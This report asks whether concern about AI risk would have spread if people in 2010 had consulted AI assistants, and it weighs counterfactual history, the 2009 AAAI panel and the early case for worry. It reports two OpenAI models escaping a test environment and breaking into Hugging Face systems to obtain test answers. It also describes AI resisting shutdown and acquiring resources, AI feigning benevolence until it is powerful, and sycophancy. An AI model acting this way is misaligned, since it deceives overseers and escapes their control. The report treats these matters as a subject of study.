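# Would concern about AI risk have spread if people in 2010 had asked AI assistants about it?

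## Terms and a short history of concern about machine superintelligence

In 2010, the people who worried that machines might come to outthink humans, with disastrous results, were mainly a small group writing online. Most AI researchers who commented on the worry dismissed it. By the end of 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies had publicly called for slower progress, partly for reasons those early writers would have recognised. The concern may have spread because curious people in 2010 could come across the writers' own pages and make up their own minds. One way to test this explanation is to imagine that people in 2010 looked things up by asking AI assistants, with everything else unchanged.

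Someone who typed "Could machines become smarter than us, and would that be dangerous?" into a search engine in 2010 got a page of links and had to choose among them. One might lead to a news story, another to a long essay by someone with no academic post who thought the answer was yes. An assistant like today's ChatGPT or Claude would have answered in a few paragraphs instead. The person might have found the case for worry in them, or might have read that leading researchers saw little to fear and dropped the subject. The question is whether the concern would have spread if most people who asked had come away reassured.

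In this report, "the newcomer" means a curious person who asks an AI assistant about AI risk in 2010 and has had no earlier contact with the subject or the people who wrote about it. "The minority case" means the arguments, as they stood in 2010, that machine superintelligence is possible and could be catastrophic for humanity. "The consensus dismissal" means the view of leading AI researchers around that time that such outcomes were unlikely and not worth urgent attention.

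### What the terms mean

Machine superintelligence means a machine far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a very similar definition, which includes scientific creativity, strategic planning and social skill. Superintelligence is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that does at least as well as humans on most or all intellectual tasks.

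Since September 2026, "superintelligence" has had a second, much looser meaning in the United States. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes an executive order that requires the federal government to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". Under that usage, the software behind America.gov, a new website for federal services, already counts as superintelligence. Some agencies still write "AI", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), and AI developers typically reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. People who worried about superintelligence in 2010 meant the hypothetical kind.

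The British statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He began with a machine that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than people can. The better machine could do the same, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good's premises don't determine how fast this would happen, and people who accept the first steps of the argument still disagree about the speed. If each improvement is much harder to find than the one before, the process could become very slow. AI companies now discuss a similar idea called "recursive self-improvement", in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors.

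Good was partly optimistic about ultra-intelligent machines. The online collection *All quotes from Irving John Good's* includes the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good also called such a machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Much of the later argument is about that condition.

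In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A permanent worldwide tyranny would count even if billions of people lived under it, but a terrible war from which humanity recovered would not. Machine superintelligence could pose such a risk even if the machines didn't hate people. In a thought experiment Bostrom published in 2003, a very capable machine with the goal of making paperclips is dangerous because that goal gives it no reason to leave room for anyone.

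An AI assistant is a conversational system that answers questions in its own words, with or without searching the web. It is built on a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train the model by having it predict the next fragment of text across an enormous quantity of books, articles and websites. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right fragments more likely. The trained model contains a great deal of information about the world and about how people write about it, including which opinions appear often and which rarely do.

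At this point the model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may produce three more questions, as if it were continuing a list. Developers therefore add post-training. In one common form, people write sample answers or rate the model's attempts, and further training moves the model toward the answers they prefer. Post-training gives an assistant its conversational manner and much of its way of handling disputed subjects. Many assistants can also search the web, read some of the results, and base their replies on those pages as well as on their training.

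The answer a newcomer gets therefore depends on post-training and search as well as on what people had written by 2010. Even if the training text included the minority case, the assistant might leave it out because post-training favoured expert opinion or because its search returned only well-known outlets. The case could also reach the newcomer intact.

### Who was worried in 2010

The worry is much older than the internet. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would eventually hold supremacy over the world, and in 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, expected them at some stage "to take control". Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, published a warning about automation in 1960. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1993, and in April 2000 the software entrepreneur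 Bill Joy listed superintelligent robots among the dangers to human survival in an essay for *Wired*. These were occasional pieces, and most of the writers returned to other work. After 2000, a few people made the subject their job for the first time.

By 2010 they had gathered around a handful of places:

- The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small nonprofit in California. It took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.
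- Overcoming Bias was a blog that the economist Robin Hanson started. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, wrote there at length.
- LessWrong was a community site about reasoning that grew out of Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias. It became an important place to discuss AI risk.
- The Future of Humanity Institute was Bostrom's research centre at the University of Oxford. It studied threats to humanity in general, with AI among them. Oxford closed it in 2024.

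These groups overlapped. When Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited an academic volume on global catastrophic risks in 2008, Yudkowsky wrote the chapter on AI. The Singularity Institute began as an effort to build a self-improving AI that would be friendly to people, not as a group worried about AI, and its stated mission kept that aim until 2006. *Timeline of AI safety*, a web chronology of the field, describes 2000 to 2012 as a period of close ties with transhumanism, the movement that hopes to improve human beings through technology. Those ties probably didn't help the minority persuade sceptical outsiders.

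*Timeline of AI safety* lists only two key funders for the period: the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

### The rise in outline

The dates up to 2023 mostly follow *Timeline of AI safety*.

- July 2000: Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky found the Singularity Institute.
- 2005: Nick Bostrom sets up the Future of Humanity Institute.
- November 2006: Robin Hanson starts Overcoming Bias.
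- 2009: LessWrong opens, and a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers, voices scepticism about an intelligence explosion.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, and Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking voice concern.
- 2015: Researchers sign an open letter on making AI robust and beneficial, and OpenAI starts up with the backing of Musk and Sam Altman.
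- 2016: Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, makes AI safety a focus area.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- May 2023: Hundreds of AI experts and public figures sign a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- July 2026: More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to help build the means to slow AI development.
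- September 2026: Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, calls for slower gains in AI capabilities, and Altman and Musk agree.

### Where concern stands in late 2026

The signatories of the July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, according to Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, but didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. They were especially concerned about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. They turned to government because no single company could risk slowing down alone, even though developers were coming to think that progress might soon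 require a slowdown, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A security breach had alarmed the industry shortly before. According to Nolan, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in search of the answers to the test they were taking.

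Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave that incident as one of two reasons for a change of mind. Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of AI agents, just as badly aligned with what its makers wanted, might be able to take over the entire internet. The other reason was recursive self-improvement, which Amodei said had drastically sped up AI progress since about the summer. Amodei proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside each company, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the first step.

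Both of those reasons come from 2026. Someone could accept them without having read anything the Singularity Institute or LessWrong published in 2010, so the agreement among company heads is weak evidence that the early writing was necessary. Amodei also thought that the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

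People who want a slowdown also disagree about what form it should take. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation with risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and limits on speed, but called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, go further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposing that countries agree to keep anyone from building superintelligence prematurely. Estimates of the danger vary too. Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, though he rated the risk from existing models as low. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics among AI scientists, argues that a superintelligent machine would have no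 drive to preserve itself unless somebody programmed one in.

The US government has been much less receptive. When Amodei, Altman and Musk spoke up in September, President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Later that month six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page White House accord that provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu describes it as self-regulation. Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only a start.

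Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation has largely stalled. That could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. According to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Amodei's own proposals have had a cool reception outside Anthropic. Anthropic used the vocabulary of the early writers in a leaked prospectus for its planned sale of shares, warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

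## The argument and what the thought experiment must hold fixed

"The replay" is the imagined rerun of history from 2010, with AI assistants as the usual way to look things up. What newcomers lose in it is open access, which means reaching an author's own pages through links, searches or forums. The argument that the replay would have gone differently has four premises:

1. An assistant working from the record of 2010 would have given the consensus dismissal and little of the minority case.
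2. Most newcomers would have stopped there.
3. People who mattered to the later history came in through reading they would then have missed.
4. No other route would have replaced that reading in time.

If all four are true, concern would have come later, been weaker, or never arrived. These outcomes are very different, and a two-year delay might be hard to detect by 2026.

There is a gap between premises 2 and 3. People who give money to an obscure institute or change careers because of an essay are rare, and they are probably more stubborn than the average newcomer. Suppose 95 newcomers in 100 accepted the assistant's answer and the other five kept investigating. If those five included everyone who later mattered, premise 2 would be true and the conclusion could still be false. So the argument must also show either that the stubborn newcomers would have stopped too, or that the rest mattered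 in some other way, for example as an audience that encouraged the writers to continue.

Premises 1 and 2 are mostly empirical. Documents from 2010 show what a newcomer could have found, and anyone can put the newcomer's question to a current assistant or to a vintage model (a language model trained only on text from before a chosen date). Research on how people use assistants bears on whether they stop at the first answer, although its participants grew up with a different internet. Premise 3 is partly empirical and partly counterfactual. An interview or an old blog post can establish how someone came to the subject, but not that they would otherwise have missed it. Premise 4 is almost entirely counterfactual, which makes it the hardest to check.

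Even if each of the four premises is likely, it may be unlikely that all four are true. *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (Lebow, 2000) illustrates this with the suggestion that neither world war would have happened if Mozart had lived to 65, because he would have created a musical style that held back romanticism, and with it nationalism. That story has at least five steps, and if each has a 50% chance, the whole has a chance of about 3%. If each of the four premises here has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. At 70% each, it is about 24%. The chance that concern would have been weaker in the replay could be higher than these figures, because assistants might have held it back in some way that the four premises leave out.

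### How to discipline a historical "what if"

Many historians think counterfactual exercises like this one are worthless, and E. H. Carr compared them to a parlour game. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, warns of "counterfactuals of convenience", which people construct to support an interpretation they already hold. The temptation is strong here, since anyone who wrote for LessWrong in 2010 has a reason to think their writing mattered. But Levy also points out that causal claims imply counterfactuals. Someone who says that LessWrong helped to spread concern is also making a claim about what would have happened without it.

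The philosopher David Lewis opened *Counterfactuals* (1973) with the sentence "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over". On his account, the sentence is true if kangaroos topple over in the possible worlds where they have no tails but which otherwise resemble ours as closely as that allows. A world where tailless kangaroos get about on crutches is less like ours, so it doesn't make the sentence false. More exactly, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some world with both A and C is more like ours than any world with A but without C.

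Much then depends on what makes a world close. In a 1979 paper, Lewis proposed that in ordinary cases the closest worlds match ours exactly until shortly before the change. A small local breach of natural law, which Lewis called a miracle, brings the change about, and events follow the usual laws after that. For the replay, this means that everything up to 2010 stays as it was, but anything later has to follow from the replay's own earlier events. We can't assume, for instance, that Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* in 2014.

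Lewis wanted this account to explain why later events depend on earlier ones and not the other way round. Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that it fails in many ordinary cases. That is a serious problem for a general theory, but a much smaller one for a historian, who can stipulate that causes come first.

Nelson Goodman worked on a related problem in the 1940s. His example was a dry match that nobody scratched. We want to say that it would have lit if someone had scratched it, and we hold fixed that it was dry and that oxygen was present. But if we instead hold fixed the oxygen and the fact that the match didn't light, we get the absurd result that the match would have been wet if scratched. Goodman's solution was to hold fixed only what is "cotenable" with the change, meaning what would still have been true if the change had happened.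 Goodman saw that this is circular, because we need one counterfactual to judge another, but it is still a good way to catch mistakes.

The best-known rule for historians, from Tetlock and Belkin's *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), is to disturb as few well-established facts as possible. A history in which Franz Ferdinand survives his visit to Sarajevo in 1914 fits the rule very well. In Lebow's account, the archduke's car stopped in front of the assassin because the cars ahead had taken a wrong turn, so a slightly better-organised procession would have saved him. Levy calls such cases "minimal rewrite" counterfactuals. At the other extreme are "miracle" counterfactuals, which require no explanation of how the imagined world could have come out of the real one. (Lewis uses "miracle" more strictly.) The rule excludes, for example, a history in which Napoleon has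 missiles (Virmajoki 2020, *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*).

No wrong turn or lucky accident would have produced AI assistants in 2010, any more than it would have given Napoleon missiles. The assistants needed about another decade of improvements in chips, a network design that Google researchers published only in 2017, and investors willing to pay for enormous training runs. Lebow criticises a claim about the Black Death on similar grounds. Quarantines might have saved many lives in the fourteenth century, but the authorities would first have had to believe that people could affect the spread of disease, and then impose quarantines over the merchants' objections.

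So the replay fails the minimal-rewrite rule, but it can still be useful. Lebow thinks miracle counterfactuals are valuable for testing interpretations, and cites John Mueller's study of a Cold War without nuclear weapons, which Mueller used to ask whether the weapons had kept the peace. Virmajoki argues that even a far-fetched change can show that one thing explains another, but admits that far-fetched cases are hard to judge because there are so few historical cases to compare them with.

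### An assistant in 2010 would have been news

A more damaging objection is that the assistant's existence might have changed the expert opinion it was supposed to report. The Siri app, which came out in February 2010, could find a restaurant and book a table. A program that could explain quantum mechanics, write working code and discuss its own limitations would have astonished people. Researchers who had dismissed machine superintelligence as fantasy would have had to wonder what else they had misjudged. Many might have stopped dismissing it, and then the assistant would have had no consensus dismissal to report.

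The events after ChatGPT's release give this some support. Within six months, hundreds of experts and public figures had signed the statement on extinction risk. The timing alone doesn't prove that ChatGPT changed their minds, and sceptics such as LeCun have kept their view even though assistants are now widely used. But even a partial shift in expert opinion would undermine the thought experiment by mixing two effects, since fewer people would read the minority's pages and more would see for themselves why the minority might be right.

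In Goodman's terms, the consensus dismissal of AI risk may not be cotenable with a public assistant in 2010, because the existence of such an assistant might have changed the consensus. Jon Elster raised the same kind of objection to Robert Fogel's claim that the American economy of the nineteenth century would have grown only slightly more slowly without railroads. According to Lebow, Fogel based this partly on the idea that people would have had a strong incentive to invent the internal combustion engine sooner. Elster replied that if the technology to produce cars had existed, it would almost certainly have led to railroads as well.

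We can avoid the objection by imagining a device that nobody finds interesting. It answers as fluently as ChatGPT or Claude, but draws only on what people had written by 2010 (or by 2013, for a question someone asks in 2013). People learn nothing from its existence and think of it much as they think of the phone book. It doesn't lead any researcher to revise a forecast or any investor to start a company to build a better one.

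Virmajoki defends stipulations like this, which may look like cheating, with an example about breakfast. Had there been no oatmeal in the kitchen, Virmajoki would have eaten bread. A pedant could object that oatmeal doesn't just disappear, and that its disappearance might have made the owner paranoid enough to end up in hospital. That objection is about the strangeness of the imagined morning rather than about what Virmajoki would have eaten. Virmajoki advises holding fixed anything that would change only because the scenario is strange.

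Astonishment at a talking machine belongs only partly in that category. People in 2010 would have been astonished because the machine was out of its time, and the stipulation rightly removes that. But a fluent assistant is evidence about the progress of AI in any year, including 2022, and the stipulation removes that evidence too. Lebow calls "surgical" counterfactuals "no more realistic than surgical air strikes", because causes interact and changing one usually disturbs others. The stipulation therefore narrows the question from how early AI assistants would have affected concern about AI to what would have happened if something had answered newcomers' questions in place of the minority's pages.

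The narrower question is worth asking, but the repair has several costs:

- It favours the argument. A real assistant would have pushed some people toward concern simply by existing, and the device can't. So if a historical step turns out not to have needed open access even in the replay, that is fairly strong evidence. A finding that a step did need it is weaker evidence about what real assistants would have done.
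- It requires odd behaviour from the newcomer, who asks a machine whether machines could become intelligent, gets an articulate reply, and draws no conclusion from having got one.
- The text of 2010 doesn't settle how the device answers, because post-training matters too. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom were worried about AI risk, developed an important method for it in 2017. A device with the manners of a current assistant therefore borrows something from the history that the replay is supposed to test.
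- It gives up any direct check. Lebow notes that miracle counterfactuals, by definition, don't have to pass real-world tests.

Everything else stays the same. The minority keep writing, and people who already knew their work in 2010 still know it. Friends still talk, professors still lecture and bookshops still sell books. The one remaining choice is how much of the web the device replaces. If it replaced only the search box, a reader of an economics blog could still click on a link to Overcoming Bias, and the argument would lose many of its best cases. To test the argument fairly, the replay should assume that people who can ask a device also browse much less, so that links and forums bring in few newcomers.

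### Three versions of the assistant

How much of the minority case gets through may depend heavily on what the assistant can do and on how people question it.

In the simplest version, the assistant answers from its training, without searching the web. A view that few people wrote about may hardly appear in a short answer. Even if the assistant mentions that some people disagree, the newcomer may get no link. Premise 1 is probably most likely to be true in this version.

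If the assistant searches the web, its answer also depends on which pages the search engines of 2010 ranked highly. The assistant might read a critical newspaper article and repeat the criticism. It might also cite and link to an essay by Yudkowsky, and a newcomer who clicked the link would be back on the open web.

In the last version, a newcomer persistently questions either kind of assistant. After hearing that most experts see little to fear, the newcomer asks who disagrees, what the dissenters' best argument is, and how the experts reply. An afternoon of this might bring out most of the minority case, if the assistant has it at all. But assistants tend to agree with or flatter the user, which is called sycophancy, so a newcomer who sounds worried might get a more worrying answer than one who sounds amused.

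Whether someone keeps asking depends more on the person than on the assistant. If the people who mattered to the spread of concern were unusually stubborn, this version is the most relevant to them, and they could still have become concerned even if the assistant reassured casual users.

### Testing each historical step

"Concern spread" is too big an event to judge all at once. It consists of smaller steps, such as a donor's first gift or an author's decision to write a book, and a historian can ask the same four questions about each:

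- What did the person read or hear, and how did they come across it? An account from the time is better than one from twenty years later.
- Would an assistant have passed it over? The answer may differ among the three versions.
- Was another route open?
- How long would the delay have been?

The question about other routes is needed because history can return to its old course after a diversion. Lebow's example is the Spanish Armada. The historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker think Spain could easily have landed an army in England in 1588 and would then almost certainly have conquered the country. They also think England would have freed itself fairly soon, because the next Spanish king was much less capable. Similarly, someone who missed an essay in 2010 could have heard its argument from a colleague in 2012.

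The answers lead to one of three verdicts. A step depended on open access if it would have failed or come much later without that access. Open access hastened a step if the step would have happened anyway after a modest delay. A step was independent if open access made little or no difference to whether or when it happened.

Any cutoff between a modest delay and a long one is arbitrary, but five years is reasonable for this history. Someone who arrived in 2015 instead of 2010 would have missed the period when the field was tiny and a single recruit or donor could make a large difference. Some steps also had deadlines. If a gift kept an organisation from closing, a delay of six months could have been as bad as no gift.

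In an invented case, a programmer looks up intelligent machines in 2010, spends a month reading Yudkowsky's posts, and goes to work for the Singularity Institute in 2012. Suppose an assistant would not have mentioned those posts. If the programmer had an old friend who had worked at the institute since 2005 and liked to talk about it, the verdict is probably "hastened". If the programmer knew nobody interested in the subject, it is probably "depended". If the programmer had a friend who only discovered the subject on a blog in 2011, the replay may have removed the friend's route as well, so the friend can't count as an alternative until somebody has checked whether the friend would still have discovered it.

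Two psychological biases affect these judgements, in opposite directions. People who know how events turned out tend to think the outcome was inevitable, which would lead to too many verdicts of "independent". Imagining alternatives in detail has the opposite effect. Lebow and Tetlock asked foreign policy experts how inevitable the Cuban missile crisis had been. One group got only the question, a second was also shown three moments at which the crisis might have gone differently, and a third was given those moments with arguments for why each alternative was plausible. The more help the experts had in imagining alternatives, the less inevitable they thought the crisis was. Lebow regards this effect as a useful corrective to hindsight, but it is also a reason to be careful with a method that involves going through history step by step and imagining how each step could have failed.

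Apparent turning points may not matter much either. For *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?* (2021), Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock interviewed 15 experts on US-China relations, read the work of many more, and sorted their opinions into four schools of thought. They then estimated what each school would forecast if certain past events had gone differently. Among the analysts most worried about China, supposing that Taiwan had prepared better for an attack lowered the estimated chance that China would lash out militarily within ten years only from 39% to 32%. Other supposed turning points also moved the forecasts very little.

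That was a pilot study, and the numbers were the researchers' own estimates of what the experts believed. As Scoblic and colleagues say, there is no gold standard for judging counterfactuals, because nobody can rerun history. Still, their result suggests a further check on verdicts of "depended". A person may be right that a blog post converted them in 2010, but later history might have gone the same way without the post or the person.

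## What a newcomer could find about machine superintelligence in 2010

The argument's first premise is that an assistant drawing on what had been written by 2010 would have passed on little of the minority's case for worry. Whether this is true depends partly on how assistants answer questions and partly on what that writing contained. AI researchers had made one formal statement that the radical outcomes were unlikely, and several had made sceptical remarks individually. But the case for worry was also in print, often in more respectable places than its reputation suggests.

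### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of AAAI, commissioned a study of the long-term effects of AI on society. The panel had 25 members, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. The full list, which is still on AAAI's website, includes some of the best-known researchers of the time, such as Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell and Barbara Grosz. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hanson weren't on the panel, but its members did know about the worry, since its terms of reference cite Good and Vinge, and one of its tasks was to respond to fears that people might lose control of intelligent computers.

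The members divided into three groups. David McAllester chaired the one on the pace of progress and concerns about control. After several months of email and phone calls, 19 of the 25 met for a weekend in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California where molecular biologists had discussed the safety of recombinant DNA in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, admitted that the symbolism was limited, because the biologists had met during a moratorium on research into a fast-moving technology, whereas AI scientists openly described their own progress as "somewhat disappointing in its pace".

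IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) announces a one-hour session at a conference in Pasadena that July, where six members joined the co-chairs to present highlights of the study. The co-chairs' interim report followed in August and is the main document of the consensus dismissal. It records "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and about large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group on control thought that the public, science fiction writers and futurists dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked more ordinary opportunities and problems. It suggested telling people outside the field about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists were comfortable. A one-line summary of this would probably have reassured a reader.

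The next part of the report gets much less attention. The panelists felt that more research would be valuable on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems", to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", and thought that technical work could clarify how likely one was and what the risks were. The minority wanted something similar. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), a short summary of the Singularity Institute's position, proposed that researchers model how AI might grow and what risks it might bring.

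The report also gives almost no reasons for the panel's scepticism. Horvitz and Selman say that the rationale for scientists' comfort needs to be shared, but they don't give it, and they note that the final report was still to come. The remark about disappointing progress comes closest to a reason. So a newcomer who asked why the experts saw little to fear would have learned very little from the experts' own main document.

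People on LessWrong noticed this too. One of them had asked McAllester whether there had been any progress in sharing the rationale, and in January 2011 he quoted McAllester's emailed reply. McAllester wrote that many people had supported the wording, but he thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of "an AI chain reaction" in the next few decades. He added, "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen."

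This is surprising from the chair of the group that dealt with control. The consensus was that an intelligence explosion was unlikely and wasn't worth urgent attention, and McAllester plainly rejected the first claim. But that doesn't put McAllester on the minority's side, because someone who is trying to start a chain reaction presumably doesn't expect it to be a catastrophe.

Horvitz's view was also mixed. He doubted that one of the virtual receptionists he worked on could lead to something that takes over the world, and compared the idea to a kite evolving into a 747. When an interviewer asked whether he therefore found the singularity ridiculous, he said no, he had "mixed feelings". The "singularity" was the usual name in 2010 for the moment when machines outstrip human intelligence, though people also used it for several other ideas. An assistant that summarised the report accurately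 would have left out both men's views, because the report includes neither.

### Was there a consensus?

The twenty-five members were a small sample of a large field, and the society's president had brought them together. Horvitz and Selman don't report a vote or say how many members shared the scepticism. Their report is good evidence of what prominent researchers would publicly endorse, but weaker evidence of what AI researchers in general thought.

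Other remarks are mostly similar, though some are older. In 2001 Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and an editor at the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, said he wasn't concerned about whether AI would be friendly. He thought making a system reasonably intelligent was so hard that making it friendly would be easy by comparison. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote in *The Singularity Is Far* that superintelligent AIs might exist in a hundred years, but that they were less likely than many enthusiasts supposed and were no reason to neglect war or climate change. *Singular Simplicity*, in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, criticized the charts that enthusiasts liked to show, arguing that a sharp rise in productivity after 1750 reflects the spread of capitalism and doesn't measure technological progress.

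Some people who weren't worried held views that are hard to classify. In *What about the Singularity?*, an undated page on the University of Michigan's website, an AI professor imagines a machine that thinks at human level but a million times faster. Left alone over a weekend, it would have thousands of years of subjective time to decide what to do next. The professor doesn't worry much, because the machine would probably go insane from boredom, but grants that it might otherwise destroy humanity, deliberately or by accident. A survey might have counted this view as "not worried", which would be accurate but would omit both the professor's reason and the concession that such a machine could be dangerous.

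Many researchers may simply not have thought about the question. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who became a funder of the Singularity Institute, told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that AI developers he had talked to "aren't necessarily aware of these issues". He also quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, urging other developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Tallinn was not neutral, but if he was right about the developers, much of the apparent consensus was a lack of interest, which is weaker evidence against a danger than a considered rejection would be.

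Surveys from the time produced conflicting results on whether and when machines would match human intelligence. At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the respondents, 41% said in more than 50 years and another 41% said never. In 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at an AGI conference. Most expected human-level AI within decades, but they disagreed widely about whether it would do harm. In January 2011 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed 35 people at an Oxford conference, and the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050.

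The two surveys with short timelines overstate how common those views were, because people who attend a conference on AGI have mostly decided already that AGI is possible, and Bostrom's own institute had organised the Oxford event. The Dartmouth result fits the dismissive consensus much better, but it is about timing rather than danger. Vincent Müller and Bostrom did not run larger polls until 2012 and 2013. Their respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, and about a one-in-three chance that it would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity.

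In 2010, it was fair to say that most leading AI researchers who had commented were sceptical. A careless summary could easily turn this into the inaccurate claim that experts had studied the danger and found it negligible.

### The minority case as it stood

Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that nobody could be confident that AI with human-level intelligence would arrive in the next few decades, because nobody knew how to build it. But researchers' past overconfidence, most famously around the 1956 Dartmouth workshop where the field got its name, didn't show that AI would never succeed. Researchers had since gained better algorithms, cheaper hardware and enormous datasets. Given the stakes, it seemed best to plan for the possibility that AI would come fairly soon.

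Vinge's predictions were much bolder. In the abstract of his paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "the human era will be ended" shortly after. He gave 2005 to 2030 as the likely window. Vinge (2010) kept to the same schedule in *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a talk that July, and called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the relatively near future. He gave the talk at IAAI-10, an AAAI conference, less than a year after AAAI's panel had advised outreach about how unlikely such outcomes were.

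Good's argument doesn't establish how quickly AI would improve. Yudkowsky and colleagues granted that improvements might get harder to find, but thought the process would probably be fast. If software was the bottleneck, as most of the field believed, cheap hardware might be plentiful by the time someone wrote the right program, and people could run many copies at high speed. They also doubted that human intelligence was near a ceiling, because humans are the first, and so "possibly dumbest", species able to build a technological civilisation. An AI that could do research as well as a person might therefore become superintelligent before anyone had time to develop adequate safety measures.

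In a 2010 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers put the argument into a form that other philosophers could attack. He argued that there will be human-level AI, and that this will lead to AI somewhat beyond human level, which will lead to AI far beyond it. Each step assumes that nothing prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision not to proceed. Chalmers also discussed keeping the first such systems inside a simulated world, where people could study them before letting them affect ours. According to the LessWrong Wiki's summary, he concluded that we would need to build the right values into the first AIs.

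None of this makes superintelligence dangerous by itself. Bostrom's 2003 paper, the source of the paperclip example, adds part of the argument for danger. It says that a superintelligence needn't share human motives and would tend to keep its original final goal, because changing the goal would make it less likely to be achieved. Yudkowsky and colleagues give the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill he knew would make him want to kill people. The result could therefore be good or very bad, depending on the superintelligence's original goal.

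Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives" explains why AIs with many different goals could be dangerous in the same ways. An AI can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and stays switched on. A sufficiently capable chess-playing robot would therefore have a reason to acquire more computers and resist being switched off, even though its designers only wanted it to play chess. Omohundro thought preventing this was possible but would take careful design.

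Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter warns against imagining an AI as a kind of person. Human minds are a tiny part of the enormous space of possible minds, so an AI might do terrible things without feeling anything like anger. In the chapter's best-known line, the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Yudkowsky separates philosophical failure, in which the designers choose the wrong goal, from technical failure, in which the system doesn't do what they intended. His example of technical failure is a possibly apocryphal story about a neural network that the US Army wanted to use to spot camouflaged tanks. The network did very well on the researchers' photographs, but it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead.

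The 2010 summary adds that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful, since people would destroy it if it showed its real goals too early. Many different designs could therefore look safe at first. If so, good behaviour in testing is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A sceptic could reasonably object that this also makes the case harder to refute.

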